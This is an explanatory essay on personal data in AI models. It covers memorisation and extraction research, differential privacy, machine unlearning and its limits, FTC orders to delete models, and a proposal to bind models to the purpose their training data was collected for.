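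Training adjusts a language model to reduce its errors in predicting the next word. General patterns are enough to predict most text, but not a particular person's phone number, which the model can get right only by storing it in some form. Researchers can test for this by giving the model the words that came before a passage in its training data and checking whether it reproduces the passage word for word.

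Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues generated a large amount of text with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and picked out 1,800 passages that looked memorised (*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, 2021). They confirmed that 604 came from the training data, including some people's contact details. Some had appeared in only one document. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues, 2023) found that larger models memorise more, and that models are more likely to memorise text that is repeated many times in their training data. Removing duplicates therefore reduces memorisation, but it doesn't protect everyone.

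Developers also try to remove personal details from data before training. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, checked how well this had worked for CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion images and captions from the web. They found credit card and passport numbers, and estimated that at least 136,000 of the images showed people's CVs. A program meant to blur faces had, by their estimate, missed at least 100 million. They acknowledge that a model trained on such data won't necessarily reveal it, but a developer that relied on the cleaning would have had much less protection than it thought.

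### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a model can depend on any one person. Let D be a set of training data that includes a runner's routes, and D′ the same data without them. The training procedure M involves some randomness, so it could produce many different models from either set. The procedure is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

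P[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) is in S] + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. The number δ is a tiny allowance for failure. If we ignore it, adding the runner's routes can't make any result more than e^ε times as likely as it would have been without them. The parameter ε (epsilon) therefore measures how much privacy she might lose, and smaller values protect her better.

For example, suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the company trained on her routes, and then examines the model.

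| ε | Most that her data can multiply the probability of any result | Most confident he can become that her data was used |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% |

These are worst cases, and real attackers usually learn much less. But a company that advertises differential privacy with an ε of 8 has guaranteed very little.

In the usual method, the training procedure calculates how each example would change the parameters, caps the size of that change, and adds random noise to the total. The cap stops one unusual example from having a large effect, and the noise hides the effect that remains. The method makes the model less accurate, particularly on rare patterns, because the procedure can't easily distinguish a rare pattern from one person's secret.

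In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters trained in this way. The guarantee had an ε of at most 2, and Google's tests detected no memorisation, but the model performed only about as well as ordinary models from around five years earlier. The guarantee covered each passage of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) rather than each person, so someone whose secret appeared in fifty passages had much weaker protection. The running company would also have to choose between protecting each run and protecting each runner. If it protected each run separately, someone who had run every morning for five years would have little protection.

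Differential privacy also does not stop an insurer from using a model trained on other people's runs to score a woman's recent ones. It guarantees only that her old routes had little effect on the model.

### Machine unlearning

A company that has trained on data it shouldn't have used may want to remove that data's influence. Machine unlearning aims to produce the model the company would have had without the data. Retraining from scratch achieves this but can be extremely expensive. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing the data into parts, training a separate model on each part, and combining the models' answers. To remove a runner's routes, for example, the company would retrain only the model trained on them. But the company has to plan for this before it trains anything, and models trained on a fraction of the data tend to be less accurate.

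Most methods for removing data from language models are approximate. They train the finished model a little more to make it less likely to produce the unwanted text, while trying to preserve everything else. In *MUSE*, Shi, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested eight methods by trying to remove news articles and the Harry Potter books from models with seven billion parameters. Most methods reduced the models' ability to repeat the text or answer questions about it. With all but one, though, an outsider could still find strong signs of whether particular text had been in the training data. The methods also often made the models worse at other things, and they worked poorly when removals were repeated, as a company would need to do if its users kept leaving.

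Information that seems to have been removed from a model may also still be recoverable. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested unlearning methods that try to preserve a model's other abilities. After unlearning, the models kept on average 21 per cent of the knowledge that was meant to be removed. When the researchers rounded the parameters to a much lower precision, as people often do to run a model on cheaper hardware, the figure rose to 83 per cent. Unlearning had changed the parameters so little that rounding undid many of the changes. A regulator who tested only the full-precision model might have approved it, even though anyone could recover most of the knowledge by rounding the parameters.

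*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2024) describes a more basic problem. Even a perfect unlearning method removes only the influence of particular examples, and the model may still infer the same fact from the rest of its training data. If the influence of a runner's post about her illness is removed, the model may still reveal the illness because it was also trained on her sister's post about it. A filter on the model's answers can hide the fact, but the company still holds the information and is only promising not to show it.

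### Orders to delete whole models

The FTC has avoided these difficulties by ordering companies to delete the entire model. Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. According to the FTC, it told users it would delete their photos if they deactivated their accounts, but until at least October 2019 it kept them indefinitely. It also used faces from users' photos to develop recognition technology, which it sold to other businesses. In a settlement announced in January 2021, Everalbum agreed to delete the photos of users who had deactivated their accounts, and the face recognition models and algorithms it had developed from users' photos. The FTC had put a similar clause into its 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica, which was already bankrupt.

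Several other companies have since agreed to similar terms. In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, had to delete data that a weight-loss app had collected from children without their parents' permission, and any algorithms built on it. In 2023 the camera company Ring had to delete models derived from customers' videos that its staff had reviewed unlawfully, and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had to delete face images from its shops and the algorithms it had developed with them. In 2024 Avast, a security software company that had kept and sold people's browsing histories, had to delete the histories and the algorithms derived from them. All these cases ended in settlements, so they don't show how far a court would let the FTC go if a company contested an order.

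These orders have a big advantage over fines because the company can't keep what it gained by breaking its promise. The running company would have less reason to risk keeping old routes if it expected to lose its health model along with them. But an order may come too late. Everalbum's successor, Paravision, said it had already released a new model that didn't use Ever's photos. An order also can't easily remove copies that other people have downloaded. And none of these companies had to give up a large general-purpose model. The wrongly kept data might be a tiny fraction of what such a model was trained on, and deleting the model would also harm millions of users.

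European regulators can also order a developer to delete a model, according to the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024*. The board doesn't assume that a model trained on personal data is anonymous, and expects the developer to show that people are very unlikely to get personal data out of it. But the board held that if the developer shows this, the GDPR no longer covers the model itself, even if the original training was unlawful. It still covers any personal data that people process when they use the model.

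### Attaching the purpose to the model

In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (2025), the philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier argue that this leaves a serious gap. They imagine psychiatric patients who let a university hospital use their anonymised records and voice recordings for research. The researchers build a model that can detect depression from speech and contains no personal data.

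The researchers could then sell the model to an insurance company, which could run it on recordings of people who phone to apply for a policy. They could also give the insurer the anonymised recordings to train its own model. The GDPR restricts neither transfer. It does apply when the insurer scores a particular applicant, but applicants who refuse consent may not get insurance. The insurer might also use the prediction inside a larger calculation of risk, without displaying or storing a diagnosis. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier report that UK Biobank, a large British store of health data, shared anonymised data with insurers, and they cite this as a sign that the danger is real.

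They propose two rules. The first would let people train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which its training data was collected. The second would require anyone who trains a model on a dataset to be able to prove why the data was originally collected, and to keep to those purposes even if the data is anonymous. The insurer would break the first rule by using the hospital's model and the second by training a model on the hospital's recordings.

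Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier argue partly from trust, since patients who volunteered to improve psychiatric care didn't expect to help insurers reject people. But their main concern is the insurance applicants, who weren't in the training data. Whoever has the model can estimate the mental health of almost anyone whose voice they can record. Neither the patients' consent nor differential privacy protects those applicants. Differential privacy may even make things worse for them, because it can take the model outside the GDPR, much as it can justify removing a purpose label at Meta. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would still limit the model to its original purpose.

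To enforce the rules, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would have developers assess how others might misuse a model, including in ways the developers don't intend. If the assessment found a high-risk use, the developer would have to register the model in a public database. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier suggest building on the database of high-risk systems that the EU's AI Act already provides for. The Act also requires a new assessment if the intended purpose of a high-risk system changes, but they object that it doesn't treat selling or passing on a model as a risk in itself.

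### Is the proposal too strict, or too late?

One objection is that the first rule is stricter than the GDPR, which lets a holder reuse even identifiable data for a compatible purpose. If the depression model turned out to detect early Parkinson's disease, most patients would presumably be pleased, but they didn't give their recordings for that purpose. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier reply that limits of this kind help research, because people are more willing to volunteer if they know where the results can go. They also refer to compatible purposes in parts of the paper and in the plain-language version of the second rule on their project's website. Allowing compatible uses under both rules would deal with the Parkinson's case, but it would also bring back the uncertainty of the compatibility test, whose criteria they call rather insubstantial and arbitrary.

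General-purpose models are a harder case because the result depends on whose purpose counts. Millions of people wrote the text on the web for reasons that had nothing to do with AI, so if their purposes count, the second rule would forbid most of today's language models. If the scraping company's purpose counts, the company can name training as its purpose, as it can under the GDPR, and the rule forbids almost nothing.

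Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier rely here on registration, which they would require for very large models and for models that could affect a great many people, for instance through office software. A regulator could then check what people used the models for. That could work, but the limits would come from the regulator's view of which uses are dangerous, not from the purpose of the original data. For these models, the proposal is close to regulating uses, but it also usefully requires someone to assess the dangers before a model spreads.

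Open release creates a different problem, because anyone can copy and alter a model once its developer has published the parameters. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier say their rule would still allow publication but would bind every user to the model's stated purpose. Experience with datasets suggests that stating a purpose does little by itself to limit use. CommonPool's curators say it is for academic research and don't condone using it to train models for deployment, yet they released it under a licence that permits commercial use. Its predecessor, LAION-5B, was also meant for research, but according to Hong and colleagues, the developers of the image generators Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Imagen all trained on parts of it.

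Companies would be more likely to obey a legal duty than a curator's wishes, and large ones would probably comply most of the time. An insurer that quietly adapted a downloaded model would be much harder to catch. For high-risk models, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier therefore suggest that the regulator could refuse permission to publish and require "hosted access" instead. Users would send their queries to the developer's own computers and never receive the parameters, so the developer could turn the insurer away. This is the only part of the proposal that would physically prevent misuse. But the developer would still control who may use the model and on what terms, which fits poorly with the proposal's aim of reducing the power of AI companies.

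The law could forbid insurers to use predictions of depression, whatever model they come from. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier think it should stop insurers from getting the model in the first place, because violations are hard to prove one applicant at a time and few victims go to court. A country could do both. With a ban on the transfer, an inspector who suspected an insurer of using the running company's heart model could start with the contract of sale instead of having to find the model's effect inside a pricing formula.
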